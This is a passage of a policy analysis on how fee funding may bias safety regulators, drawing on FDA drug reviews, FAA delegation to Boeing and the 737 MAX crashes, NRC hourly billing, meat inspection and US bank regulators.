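They also found that drugs that had already been on sale abroad for a year had about 20 fewer reports of serious side effects a year in the United States than drugs that went on sale there first. The average was 60. Clinical trials usually can't detect a side effect that affects one patient in several thousand, so it is usually discovered after the drug goes on sale. When American reviews were slow, European patients often found out first. A faster FDA means that more of these discoveries happen in the United States, even if its reviewers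 make no mistakes.

### Withdrawals, and the value of getting drugs sooner

Defenders of the fees often point to the share of drugs later withdrawn. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) found that 2–3% of drugs left the market for safety reasons both before and after the fee law, with no significant difference in how long that took. Berndt's team published the same conclusion about withdrawal rates in a separate 2005 article, and Grabowski and Wang cite similar findings from the FDA and a research centre at Tufts University. Pink Sheet's *Rx Approval Times Depend On Amount, Not Source, Of FDA Funds* (2003) reported that GAO and the FDA had disagreed over whether a recent rise in withdrawals was "real".

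Withdrawals are too rare to measure leniency precisely, though. At a withdrawal rate of 3%, nine of 300 drugs would be withdrawn. If a more lenient FDA raised that rate by half, there would be 13 or 14 withdrawals, but chance could easily produce that many even at the original rate.

A flat withdrawal rate can also hide a change in approval standards. The same agency approves drugs and decides whether to withdraw them, so an agency that had become too friendly to industry might be slow to withdraw any. *How safe are new drugs?*, a study of Canadian approvals from 1990 to 2009, found that the share of drugs withdrawn stayed flat there too. But reports of side effects rose by 799% between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions rose by only 107%. If Canada had become better at spotting dangerous drugs, a constant withdrawal rate might mean that it was approving more of them.

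Philipson and colleagues also tried to weigh the harm from faster approval against the benefit. They estimated how much later each of 284 drugs would have arrived without the fee law, and used sales figures to value the time gained at $18 billion to $31 billion, depending on how much pricing power they assumed the companies had. They converted this into the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated the harm at no more than 56,000 years of life, by attributing to the fee law every safety withdrawal of a drug submitted under it and assuming that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

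On these numbers, the gain is at least three times the loss, but that ratio depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to a year of life. The paper mentions values from $100,000 to $300,000, and the published gain matches the lowest. At $300,000, the same dollar benefit equals only 60,000 to about 103,000 life-years, the low end of which barely exceeds the loss. More than half of the $18 billion is extra profit for drug companies, which isn't a health benefit in any ordinary sense. The loss also leaves out any harm from drugs that stayed on the market with inadequate warnings.

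The estimate does show why leniency isn't always bad, since patients can die waiting for a good drug. Berndt and colleagues describe a long-standing view among researchers that the FDA worries too much about approving bad drugs and too little about delaying good ones, because Congress punishes only the first mistake. If the FDA was too cautious in 1991, becoming somewhat more lenient could have saved lives. That would be an argument for faster reviews, whether industry or taxpayers paid for them.

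### Is the FDA loyal to the companies that pay?

Critics point out that industry takes part in the talks that set the FDA's goals. *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?* (2005) quotes David Graham, who had been an FDA drug safety officer for almost 20 years, as saying that the agency's mission was "to approve drugs and make industry happy". His opinion alone can't establish that industry money changed the agency's attitude, but someone in his job would be well placed to notice a change.

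There is better evidence that fees influenced which work got done. A National Academies committee that examined the FDA's 2006 budget found that the extra staff had gone largely into speeding up reviews and related work, such as meetings with companies. It warned that limited resources could make it harder for the agency to detect the risks of new drugs promptly. Having too few staff to watch for side effects after approval is a problem even if reviewers are perfectly impartial. It stems from restrictions on how the FDA could spend the money, which Congress has since loosened.

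Standards of evidence have also become more flexible. More than one in ten new drugs approved since 1992 relied on a surrogate endpoint, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022. Since 1997, over a quarter of new drugs have had "fast track" status. Since 2012, more than a fifth have had "breakthrough" status, which a company can get with preliminary clinical evidence. Congress created both designations in laws that also renewed the fees.

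The industry may have used the renewals of the fee law to get easier rules, but patients' groups also wanted faster access, and the FDA had begun to relax its requirements before any company paid a fee. Wolfe (2014), a prominent critic of the drug industry, thought the fee law probably had affected approvals. He believed the causes included the changes in law, regulation and attitudes that came with the fee law and its renewals, as well as the money.

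Drugs approved on early evidence often need new warnings later. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved this way between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, or 69%. Most of these actions added warnings or precautions, and two drugs left the market over safety. The study didn't compare these drugs with cancer drugs approved on fuller evidence, so it can't show how many of the safety actions resulted from early approval. Accelerated approval is also supposed to involve updating labels as evidence comes in.

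Defenders of the fees reply that a company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug. The FDA's goals also require only a decision, which can be a letter listing what is wrong with the application, and the agency has often sent such letters. Under the first fee law it generally met its 12-month goal for standard drugs, yet Berndt and colleagues found that only 14% of the standard drugs it eventually approved were approved within 12 months. If the agency simply wanted to please the companies that pay the fees, it would presumably have approved their drugs sooner.

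This reply works well against the charge that a company can buy an approval, but less well against concerns about deadline pressure, because a reviewer in a hurry may find it easier to approve a drug than to reject it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that approval is easier because people notice and praise a high number of approvals, companies and patients protest immediately when the FDA rejects a drug, and nobody can identify the patients whom a rejection saved. The reply also doesn't address the industry's influence as a group.

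The largest companies get faster FDA approvals, as might be expected if the agency favoured the firms that pay its fees. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) tested several explanations, including regulatory capture, on 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. It concluded that large firms got faster approvals mainly because reviewers knew them better from earlier applications and because the FDA favoured the first drugs for a disease. Familiarity could still make reviewers more lenient, but a firm would gain it by submitting many drugs, whoever paid for the reviews.

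The FDA's treatment of outside advice doesn't suggest much leniency either. According to the 2026 review of influences on FDA decisions, the agency usually follows its advisory committees, and when it disagrees with them, it tends to be more cautious than they were. However, this is only partly reassuring because the FDA doesn't consult committees about every drug.

The biggest gap in the research is that the safety studies cover only drugs the FDA approved. If fees made the agency more lenient, the effect should be clearest in drugs it would have rejected under taxpayer funding, so a good test also needs data on rejected drugs. Carpenter and his co-authors left these out of their 2012 study partly because the FDA doesn't consistently release data on them. Side-effect reports also can't identify drugs that are harmless but ineffective, which a regulator trying to favour companies might well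 approve first.

A researcher with complete records could compare companies that paid the application fee with those that didn't have to. Grabowski and Wang came closest by looking separately at orphan drugs, which are usually exempt. They found no significant difference in serious reactions between orphan drugs and other drugs. But orphan drugs treat rare diseases, often with few alternatives, so the FDA may judge them differently for reasons unrelated to money. And if the FDA favors the industry as a whole, exempt companies would benefit too.

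## Who pays for checking that aircraft are safe?

American aircraft makers contribute very little to the budget of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, but they employ many of the people who do the FAA's certification work. American drug companies, by contrast, help to fund their regulator, and government employees review the drugs. Britain and the European Union charge the aviation industry for most of what their aviation regulators spend.

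*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) describes the three main approvals an airliner needs before it can carry passengers. A type certificate approves the design. A production certificate lets a company build aircraft to that design, once the regulator has reviewed its factory and quality controls. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

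### American passengers fund the FAA

Most of the FAA's money comes from the Airport and Airway Trust Fund, which Congress created in 1970 and finances with taxes on flying. The 2026 rates in FAA's *Airport and Airway Trust Fund (AATF) Fact Sheet* (2026) include 7.5% of a domestic fare, $5.30 for each domestic flight and $23.40 for each international arrival or departure. These taxes add $20.30 to a $200 nonstop domestic ticket. Cargo and fuel taxes bring in much less. Passengers paid about 93% of the $23.1 billion in taxes that the fund received in fiscal year 2025.

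The fund covered 93% of the FAA's regular budget that year, or $19.5 billion out of $21.0 billion. The regular budget excludes $12.5 billion that Congress provided for new air traffic control systems and $5 billion from an infrastructure law. With both included, the fund's share was about half.

Checking aircraft takes up a small part of the FAA's budget. The agency has $13.7 billion for operations in 2026, of which $9.0 billion goes to air traffic and $1.8 billion to safety oversight and certification, according to its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*. The trust fund supplies $13.0 billion of the operations money, according to OpenOMB's *Trust Fund Share of FAA Activities* (2026), but Congress has to release it each year.

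An aircraft maker normally pays the FAA nothing to review a new design, so it can't punish the agency by withholding a fee. The FAA's funding does depend on people flying. After the pandemic cut air travel, the trust fund's share of the regular budget fell from 95% in fiscal year 2021 to 70% in 2022, and general taxation made up the difference. An agency funded this way has some reason to want a busy aviation industry, but little financial reason to favor one aircraft maker over another.

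### Britain and the European Union charge industry

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) expects revenue of £237.0 million in the year to March 2027. *Statutory Charges FY2026/27 Consultation Response Document* (UK CAA, 2026) attributes £163.0 million of this to charges for licences, certificates and oversight, £30.1 million to charges connected with air traffic services, and £42.2 million to government grants. The law requires the CAA to recover its full costs and forbids it to make a profit beyond a modest financial target. The CAA estimates that its charges cost less than 50p per passenger flight.

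The CAA must consult the companies and individuals who pay before it changes a charge. Its latest consultation received 75 responses. The CAA went ahead with a 4.1% rise for inflation, but dropped a surcharge for customers who pay monthly and withdrew some changes to medical charges. This shows that payers have some influence over their bills, but not that they influence decisions about safety, which the consultation did not cover.

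The CAA also faces pressure from the government, which gives it grants. In the CAA's *The UK Civil Aviation Authority 2025 to 2026 Annual Report and Accounts* (2026), the chair, Stephen Hillier, describes a government drive for regulators to help generate growth and investment. The board discussed how to work faster and how to reduce any risk of regulatory capture. Hillier also calls government grants "pivotal" to the CAA's ability to support new companies. Ministers can have their own reasons to want quick approvals, so replacing industry fees with taxes wouldn't free a regulator from outside pressure.

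The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs for the EU. EASA's *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2026 financial year* (2026) puts its budget at €259.1 million, with €171.3 million from fees and charges and €45.2 million from an EU subsidy. Most of the rest is €37.6 million in "budgetary corrections". The estimate for fees and charges is 22% higher than the year before. *EASA feedback on Fees and Charges 2026*, from the airline association ERA, reports that a study group on the agency's finances had recommended raising fees and charges so that revenue covered all the agency's costs.

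The European Commission sets the fees that EASA charges. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2347* (2025), a company that wants a type certificate for an aircraft of more than 150 tonnes pays €2,885,540 for the first year of work. The fee is €2,377,030 for an aircraft of between 55 and 150 tonnes, a range that includes most single-aisle airliners, and €7,440 for one of 1,200 kilograms or less. After the first year, the company pays the same annual rate by the day until EASA finishes. At 2026 rates, a European company would pay about €11.9 million for a new 80-tonne airliner that took five years to certify.

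The company owes this money whether or not EASA approves the aircraft, as with the FDA's application fee. The daily charge continues until the work is done, so EASA has no immediate financial reason to hurry, and the company has a strong reason to complain about delays. To make overcharging easier to spot, EASA must keep its fee income in a separate account and give industry representatives a yearly breakdown of its costs.

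| | FAA | UK CAA | EASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget year | Fiscal 2025 | 2026–27 | 2026 |
| Regular budget | $21.0 billion | £237.0 million | €259.1 million |
| Main source | Aviation taxes, 93% | Industry charges, 81% | Fees and charges, 66% |
| Share from general government funds | 7% | 18% | 17% |
| Who sets the rates | Congress | The CAA, after consultation | The European Commission |

The FAA's budget is so much larger mainly because it employs the country's air traffic controllers.

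### How a company's employees act for the FAA

The FAA delegates certification work to companies through its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. An authorised company sets up a unit whose staff make some decisions on the FAA's behalf.

Suppose an aircraft maker wants Maria, who designs its landing gear, to join its ODA unit. The company must already have an FAA-approved procedures manual that lists what the unit may do. It then selects Maria and sends the FAA evidence of her qualifications. Under govinfo's *Title 49—Transportation*, the FAA has 30 days to approve or reject her. The FAA can let her start work before it decides, but if it rejects her, it must review every decision she made in the meantime.

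The company still employs, pays and supervises Maria. Within the limits of the manual, she can decide that a landing gear design complies with a particular safety rule, and that decision counts as the FAA's own. Other members of the unit may inspect finished aircraft and issue their airworthiness certificates. The company can also choose contractors, consultants or its suppliers' employees as members.

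The FAA still writes the safety rules and decides which tasks to delegate. It can take a task back, and it can remove Maria from the unit at any time for any reason it considers appropriate. The govinfo text also requires the FAA to audit each unit at least once every seven years. At makers of large airliners and their engines, the FAA must also assign its own staff to advise and monitor unit members. Neither the company nor the FAA may stop Maria from talking to FAA staff.

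If fairground inspection worked like this, the ride owner would choose Anna, pay her salary and decide whether she got a pay rise, while the state could veto her appointment or dismiss her as an inspector. Maria can use the government's legal authority, so she has more formal power than an outside auditor hired by a firm or an evaluator placed inside an AI company. She also has more to lose, because the company whose work she checks controls her career.

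### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the FAA cleared it to fly again 20 months later.

The FAA had certified the MAX as a new version of an existing aircraft. Boeing divided the work into certification plans, each covering part of the aircraft. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 plans to Boeing's ODA unit, according to the transportation department's inspector general, and the delegated work eventually included the safety assessment of MCAS. An FAA office with about 45 employees oversaw the unit's roughly 1,500 members.

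Boeing originally intended its MCAS software for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It later made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but key FAA staff didn't learn the full extent of the change. This made it hard for the agency to judge whether it had delegated too much.

Investigators also found pressure on the people who were supposed to represent the FAA. In September 2020 the Democratic majority staff of the House transportation committee published the results of a survey Boeing carried out in 2016. Of the unit members who responded, 39% had experienced what they saw as undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. According to the trade publication AirInsight, the House investigation and a later report on whistleblowers both described such pressure at Boeing and the engine maker General Electric, including relentless pressure to keep to schedules.

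The House staff also described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Some members of Boeing's ODA unit knew about the test, but the staff found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

The survey covered more than the MAX, and it can't show that pressure changed any particular decision. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary had found the delegation system effective and recommended that the FAA keep it. But the simulator test shows that delegation can fail even if nobody signs anything dishonestly, because unit members may notice a danger and treat it as a problem for their employer to solve.

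Direct employment by the FAA didn't guarantee independence either. The House staff found cases where FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, including over how well the MAX's rudder cables were protected from engine debris. Boeing paid no fees that could explain this. The agency's managers had worked closely with the company for years, and Congress had been pressing them to delegate more. A 2018 law required the FAA to "delegate fully" the tasks in a company's manual unless it found a safety reason to keep some for itself.

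### What the 2020 law changed

Congress repealed that instruction in December 2020 in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now review a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions that depend on them. This addresses one of the main errors in the MAX's design, Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise and correct an MCAS failure within seconds.

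The law also requires the FAA to approve each new unit member at an aircraft or parts designer, starting with those selected in 2022, and no longer lets it delegate that approval to the company. Supervisors at airliner makers can be fined for interfering with a unit member's work. FindLaw's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* defines interference to include other duties that conflict with the member's work for the FAA and "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as threats.

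This definition could cover a manager who shouts at Maria for refusing to approve a part, but it might not cover one who gives her a smaller pay rise six months later. Maria would also struggle to prove why he did it.

The same law set up a 24-member panel to examine the safety culture of companies that design and build airliners under delegated authority. Its members came from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines and other companies with that authority, along with independent experts. At least 18 members had to support a recommendation for it to be included in the panel's report.

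In February 2024, the panel reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit so that managers had fewer opportunities to interfere with members or retaliate against them, and the FAA could now veto Boeing's choice of members. But the panel concluded that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries, which Boeing still controlled, and the rankings that determine who is laid off first.

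### What Boeing has regained

Boeing kept its ODA throughout, but in 2019 the FAA stopped letting the company use it to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. In 2022 the FAA did the same for the 787 because of production problems. FAA employees issued the certificates instead.

A final inspection can miss assembly mistakes even when the regulator issues the certificate. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX in flight. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place, and the FAA, not Boeing, had issued the airworthiness certificate. By the final inspection, the cabin wall hid the place where the bolts were missing, so an independent inspector was no more likely to notice than one employed by Boeing. To catch that kind of mistake, someone has to check the work during assembly.

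The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in May 2025. From 29 September, Boeing could again issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency (FAA, 2025). On 20 July 2026, the FAA let Boeing issue them for all MAX and 787 aircraft. It explained that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in the weeks when Boeing issued the certificates and the weeks when the FAA did (FAA, 2026).

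Alternating weeks is a sensible way to compare the two arrangements, since the same factories were building the same aircraft throughout. However, the FAA gave no figures with its decision. Boeing also knew it was being tested and would regain full authority if the results were good. The comparison can't show how Boeing's inspectors will behave in a few years, when fewer people are watching and a delivery is late. It also provides little evidence about delegated design work, where the MAX's fatal problem arose.

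FAA inspectors will continue to audit Boeing and monitor critical assembly work. The agency argues that they can now spend more time looking for problems earlier in production. Given the missing bolts, this is a reasonable argument for letting Boeing issue the final certificate, provided the inspectors move to the factory floor and the FAA doesn't cut their jobs.

### Could the FAA do the work itself?

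Defenders of delegation argue that the FAA could never hire enough experts to replace company engineers. The number of people needed rises and falls as new designs come along, and the engineers who know a system best are usually the ones who work on it every day. A government inspector who arrived at the end of a project might need months to learn what those engineers already know.

The cost alone doesn't seem prohibitive. If 1,500 replacements cost $250,000 each per year, including overheads, the total would be $375 million, about a fifth of the FAA's current budget for safety oversight and certification. Spread over 500 new airliners a year, that would be $750,000 per aircraft, and airliners sell for tens of millions of dollars. The estimate is probably too high, because many unit members also do other work for their employer.

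Recruitment is a bigger obstacle. Boeing can often pay engineers more than the FAA can, and those who leave for the FAA gradually lose touch with the latest designs. European regulators charge fees, but that hasn't solved this problem. EU rules also let approved design companies verify much of their own work, and EASA checks the parts it considers most important.

The need for company expertise doesn't mean the company has to control the experts' pay, though. Maria could explain the landing gear to an FAA engineer who makes the final decision. For the riskiest systems, the FAA could hire a smaller group of specialists and recover their cost from manufacturers. Or Maria could stay at the company while the FAA decided her pay and promotion for as long as she worked in the unit. Each option would keep some of her knowledge while reducing her employer's power over her judgement.

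The FAA needs its own experts even if it delegates most of the work. Someone at the agency has to recognise when a harmless-looking change has made a system dangerous, as happened with MCAS, and take back the decision. The FAA had little capacity to do that with about 45 people overseeing 1,500 people.

### Fees for rocket launches

The FAA also licenses commercial rocket launches. Launch companies used to pay nothing for a licence, but in July 2025 Congress passed a tax and spending law that charges them by the weight of the payload. The fee starts in 2026 at 25 cents per pound, with a maximum of $30,000 per launch, and rises in stages to $1.50 per pound in 2033, with a maximum of $200,000.

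For a rocket carrying 30,000 pounds of satellites, the fee is $7,500 in 2026 and will be $45,000 in 2033. At the 2026 rate, 250 such launches in a year would raise about $1.9 million. The FAA office that licenses launches has a budget of $39.6 million this year, so taxpayers would still cover about 95% of it. The administration has asked Congress for another $17.2 million and 70 more inspectors in 2027 to deal with a licensing backlog. It expects launch and re-entry approvals to rise to 74% above their 2024 level.

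Weight is easy to measure, but it's a poor guide to how much work the FAA must do for a launch. A new rocket with a small test payload may need months of analysis, while the hundredth flight of a familiar one may need very little. Under the current fee, the familiar rocket's operator would pay more if its payload were heavier. An hourly charge would match the agency's costs better, though it could discourage new companies and would give the FAA some reason to take longer.

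Most of the money will probably come from one company, SpaceX, which carries out the large majority of American launches. It can't avoid the FAA by launching from another country, because American companies need a US licence wherever they launch. At current rates, its fees make up too little of the office's budget to give the company much leverage over the office. That could change if Congress raised the fees and cut the appropriation, leaving the office dependent on the company it regulates most.

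## How do nuclear, meat and bank regulators charge the firms they inspect?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, already charges by the hour, as the FAA might for rocket launches. Meat plants get most of their inspection free and pay only for overtime and holidays. Banks pay according to their size. They can also choose, to some extent, which regulator to pay, and that choice seems to have caused more trouble than the fees.

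### Paying by the hour at the NRC

Congress requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover about 100% of its budget, excluding certain activities, from applicants and licence holders. The budget for fiscal year 2026 is $971.5 million, including $152.6 million for excluded activities, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). After small billing adjustments, that leaves $818.8 million to collect, or 84% of the total budget.

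The NRC usually charges a company $337 for each hour NRC staff spend on work specific to that company, such as reviewing its application or inspecting its plant. The NRC calculates this rate by dividing its costs by the hours its staff spend on regulatory work.

| Cost | $ million | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits of staff doing the work | 361.3 | $154 |
| Support within their programmes | 115.3 | $49 |
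| Agency overheads | 312.3 | $133 |
| **Total, rounded** | **788.9** | **$337** |

The NRC expects the equivalent of 1,582.1 full-time staff to do this work for 1,481 hours each, not counting holidays, sick leave, training and general administration.

If five reviewers spend two years on a company's new reactor design, each working 1,481 hours a year, they work 5 × 2 × 1,481 = 14,810 hours. At $337 an hour, the company owes $4,990,970, plus the cost of any outside contractors. The bill goes up if the reviewers ask for another calculation or the company sends in a sloppy application, so companies have a reason to check their work first.

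The rate rose from $318 a year earlier because staff left, many of them under the government's deferred resignation scheme. The costs in the table fell by 3.3%, but the hours fell by almost 9%, so each remaining hour had to cover more of the overheads. Cutting a regulator's staff to save industry money can therefore raise the price of a review.

Hourly billing can also discourage companies from asking for advice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't charge for introductory meetings, but it bills for discussing the technical details of a design. A small company might put off a question until after it has settled the design, when changes cost much more.

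### Sharing the rest of the bill

Hourly and other service fees will bring in $188.2 million this year, less than a quarter of what the NRC has to collect. Annual fees supply the other $630.6 million. They pay for work no single company asked for, such as research and rulemaking, and this year they also help pay for an office move.

The NRC sorts licence holders into classes and works out what each class costs to regulate. Holders of operating power reactor licences owe $527.6 million in total, which the NRC divides equally among 95 reactors, or $5,554,000 per reactor. They also owe $325,000 per reactor towards overseeing spent fuel and the dismantling of old reactors.

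The NRC can't increase its budget just by prolonging a review, because annual fees make up whatever the hourly charges don't raise. The applicant would pay more and the owners of operating reactors would pay less. Both groups have a reason to complain about waste, but neither can choose a more lenient state to regulate its commercial reactor instead.

The equal split works reasonably well with 95 reactors. If ten closed and the NRC's costs stayed the same, the other 85 would owe about $6.2 million each. Congress has told the NRC to keep the fee below its inflation-adjusted 2015 level as far as practicable. That limit is now $6.537 million, and at today's costs the fee would reach it if only 80 reactors remained. Conversely, when the Palisades plant in Michigan returned to the operating class, it cut every other reactor's share by about $59,000.

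Setting fees is harder for classes with few licensees. The NRC divides $23.0 million among eight nuclear fuel facilities, using scores for how much regulatory effort each type of plant needs. The two that handle highly enriched uranium pay $5,827,000 each, together about half the total. If one of them closed, much of the cost of writing rules for such plants would remain.

Fees can rise sharply when few firms share a regulator's costs. The clearest example is uranium recovery, where the NRC has only one licensee apart from the Department of Energy. That company bears 90% of the class's general costs. Its annual fee rose from $27,700 to $50,300 in a year, mainly because the NRC was revising its inspection procedures. If more companies had shared the cost, they would hardly have noticed the increase. New York's charge on AI developers could have the same problem, since few companies build the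 largest models.

When the NRC exempts a university or gives a small business a discount, taxpayers usually cover the difference. These two concessions cost $24.1 million this year. The FDA instead passes such costs on to other drug companies.

### Cheaper reviews for advanced reactors

A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, gave developers of advanced reactors a lower hourly rate from October 2025. The rate, currently $154, covers the pay and benefits of the NRC's reactor staff but not overheads. At that rate, the company in the example would pay $2,280,740 for the same 14,810 hours, which is $2.7 million less. Taxpayers are contributing $19.4 million this year to cover the overheads that these companies no longer pay.

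The case for the discount is that a new company must pay for its review years before it can sell electricity. The Breakthrough Institute's *Implementing the ADVANCE Act* welcomed the discount but argued that the NRC's proposed rule interpreted eligibility too narrowly. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance wanted the discount extended to construction permits and design certifications, among other things.

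Since August 2026, the NRC has also capped its hourly charges for reviews that a company requests and that end in a final safety evaluation. President Trump ordered the caps in May 2025. He also ordered decision deadlines of 12 or 18 months, which the NRC plans to set in a separate rule.

A cap lets a company know the most it will have to pay, and it gives the NRC a reason not to waste time. But if a reviewer finds a problem after the bill reaches the cap, other licence holders or taxpayers would have to pay for the extra hours instead of the applicant, and managers might be reluctant to ask them. The discount doesn't create this pressure, because the NRC still gets paid for each extra hour and taxpayers cover the overheads.

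### Why taxpayers pay for meat inspection

A meat plant can't legally slaughter cattle for general sale without a government inspector, who looks at the animals before slaughter and examines every carcass afterwards. Taxpayers pay for inspections during normal working hours. Plants pay for those during overtime and on public holidays, at rates listed in the Food Safety and Inspection Service's *2026 Rate Changes for the Basetime, Overtime, Holiday, Laboratory Services* (2026).

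A meat plant pays nothing for inspection during the eight hours before overtime begins. If a plant with three inspectors stays open two hours late, it owes 3 × 2 × $89.68 = $538.08. If it opens for eight hours on a public holiday, when the hourly rate is $106.32 per inspector, it owes $2,551.68.

Dividing the cost this way is sensible because everyone who eats meat benefits from the basic inspection, and the plant can't refuse it. Staying open late is the plant's decision, and if overtime inspection were free, plants could schedule longer shifts at taxpayers' expense.

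The arrangement also reflects an argument from 1906, when reformers wanted industry to pay for inspection. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had just described filthy conditions in Chicago's packing houses. Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana, with President Theodore Roosevelt's support, proposed that packers pay a fee for each animal inspected. The reformers feared that if inspectors depended on Congress for yearly funding, the packers' friends there could quietly cut it.

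The packers and their allies replied that inspection served the public, so the public should pay. Cattle raisers worried that packers would recover the fee by paying less for cattle. The packers won, but Congress partly met the reformers' concern with a standing appropriation of $3 million a year, which didn't need a new vote each year. Congress tried charging the packers in the late 1940s, but returned to taxpayer funding in July 1948.

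Beveridge and Roosevelt worried less about industry money making inspectors lenient than about a hostile legislature withholding funds from inspectors who had no other income. Both risks are real, and removing one can increase the other.

The packers' own interests have since given inspectors some protection. In 2013, automatic budget cuts would have sent meat inspectors home for several days and forced plants to close. The industry lobbied hard against the furloughs, and Congress found $55 million to keep the inspectors at work. Companies have a strong reason to defend the budget of a regulator whose absence stops production, but they might not defend one that only tests products already on sale, since they could carry on without it.

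Although the meat inspection agency receives taxpayer funding, it still considers the industry's costs when setting fees. Its formula would have raised the overtime rate to $97.04 in 2026, partly because its field staff had worked fewer regular hours. The agency didn't adopt the increase because it thought the formula exaggerated its costs and that a higher rate would "unnecessarily burden industry." The NRC did raise its rate after a similar calculation, because Congress requires it to recover its costs, while the meat agency may accept less than full repayment.

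Overtime charges are hardest on small plants because they spread the charge for each inspector's hour over fewer animals. The agency has planned to spend $20 million on temporary reductions for them, according to PRIA's *USDA Wants Feedback on Small Biz Food Inspection Overtime Costs*.

### Charging banks by size

The OCC, which supervises national banks, charges each bank a fee based on its assets. The rate on each extra dollar of assets generally falls as a bank grows, so a bank with twice the assets of another pays more, but usually less than twice as much.

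The OCC can change its rates to reflect what different banks cost to supervise. For 2025 it raised the rates on assets above $40 billion by 16% and all other rates by 2.65%, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Hikes Assessment Rates for Large Banks*.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) adds a surcharge to the fees of troubled banks. Its examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A bank with less than $40 billion in assets that would normally owe $1 million owes about $1.5 million if it is rated 3 and $2 million if it is rated 4 or 5. Taken alone, the surcharge gives the OCC a financial reason to rate banks harshly. But if a bank responds to a bad rating by moving to another regulator, the OCC loses the whole fee.

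The OCC doesn't need Congress to release this money each year, which protects its examiners from the danger that worried Beveridge but also weakens elected politicians' control over the agency. *Agency Finance in the Age of Executive Government* (DeMuth and Greve, 2016) argues that regulators now rely on money from outside the annual budget to an unprecedented degree, and that some agencies have become "profit centers."

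### Countrywide chooses a new regulator

Before 2011, a company that wanted to take deposits and make home loans could choose among several kinds of charter. The OCC supervised national banks. State banks were supervised by their state's banking department and by either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised federal savings institutions, or thrifts. The OCC, the OTS and the state departments relied on fees from the institutions they chartered, so each lost income when an institution switched to another regulator's charter.

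Defenders of this system argue that a bank can escape an unreasonable regulator by switching to another, and that competition between regulators helps get rid of pointless rules. Critics fear that regulators will compete by being lenient.

Countrywide, then the largest US mortgage lender, gave up its national bank charter in 2007 and became a thrift. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) gives two reasons, citing the official inquiry into the financial crisis. The OCC had been looking more closely at Countrywide's property appraisals, and the Federal Reserve, its other regulator, disliked a type of mortgage that let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt could grow. The economist Dean Baker wrote in *Post Uncovers Countrywide's Regulator Shopping* that the company switched to get less scrutiny of its lending.

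The OTS gained a large fee-payer, but it can't have caused most of Countrywide's bad loans, because the company had made many of them before it switched regulators. By August 2007 Countrywide was struggling to borrow money, and in January 2008 it agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. The case is good evidence that a company will change regulators to avoid scrutiny, but it provides much less evidence about how much harm the new regulator's leniency did.

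Washington Mutual is a better test of that, since the OTS had supervised it for years. It had more than $188 billion in insured deposits when it collapsed in September 2008, according to the Senate investigation *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. It was also the agency's largest fee payer, supplying 12% to 15% of OTS revenue. OTS examiners had repeatedly found serious problems with the bank's lending, but their managers were slow to force it to change.

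The Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group, blamed the fees in *Neglect and Inaction*. It argued that the OTS and the OCC had come to see banks as customers and avoided doing anything that might make one leave. This explanation fits what happened, but so do others. The OTS's leaders believed in light regulation, and house prices had been rising for so long that many people outside the agency also underestimated the danger.

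Congress abolished the OTS in 2011 and gave most of its federal thrifts to the OCC. Supervision of the former OTS banks became stricter, even though the OCC also depended on fees. Fee funding alone therefore can't explain why the OTS was so lenient. The stricter supervision doesn't seem to have reduced credit to small businesses, since the banks' lending to them rose by roughly 10% on average.

### Do regulators go easier on banks that pay more?

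Banks that pay high fees are larger than banks that pay low ones, and regulators may treat large banks differently for many reasons other than fees. To separate the effect of fees from that of size, Kisin and Manela (2014), in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, used the points at which the fee schedule changes slope. A bank just above one of these points is much like a bank just below it, but each extra dollar of its assets adds a different amount to its regulator's income.

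They found that higher fees led to more lenient regulation, which let banks take more risk. This is some of the most direct evidence that money from a regulated firm can affect its regulator's judgement. However, their method measures the effect of small differences in fees between similar banks, so it can't show how a regulator would behave if it depended on one company for a seventh of its income, as the OTS did, or if its banks couldn't switch to another regulator.

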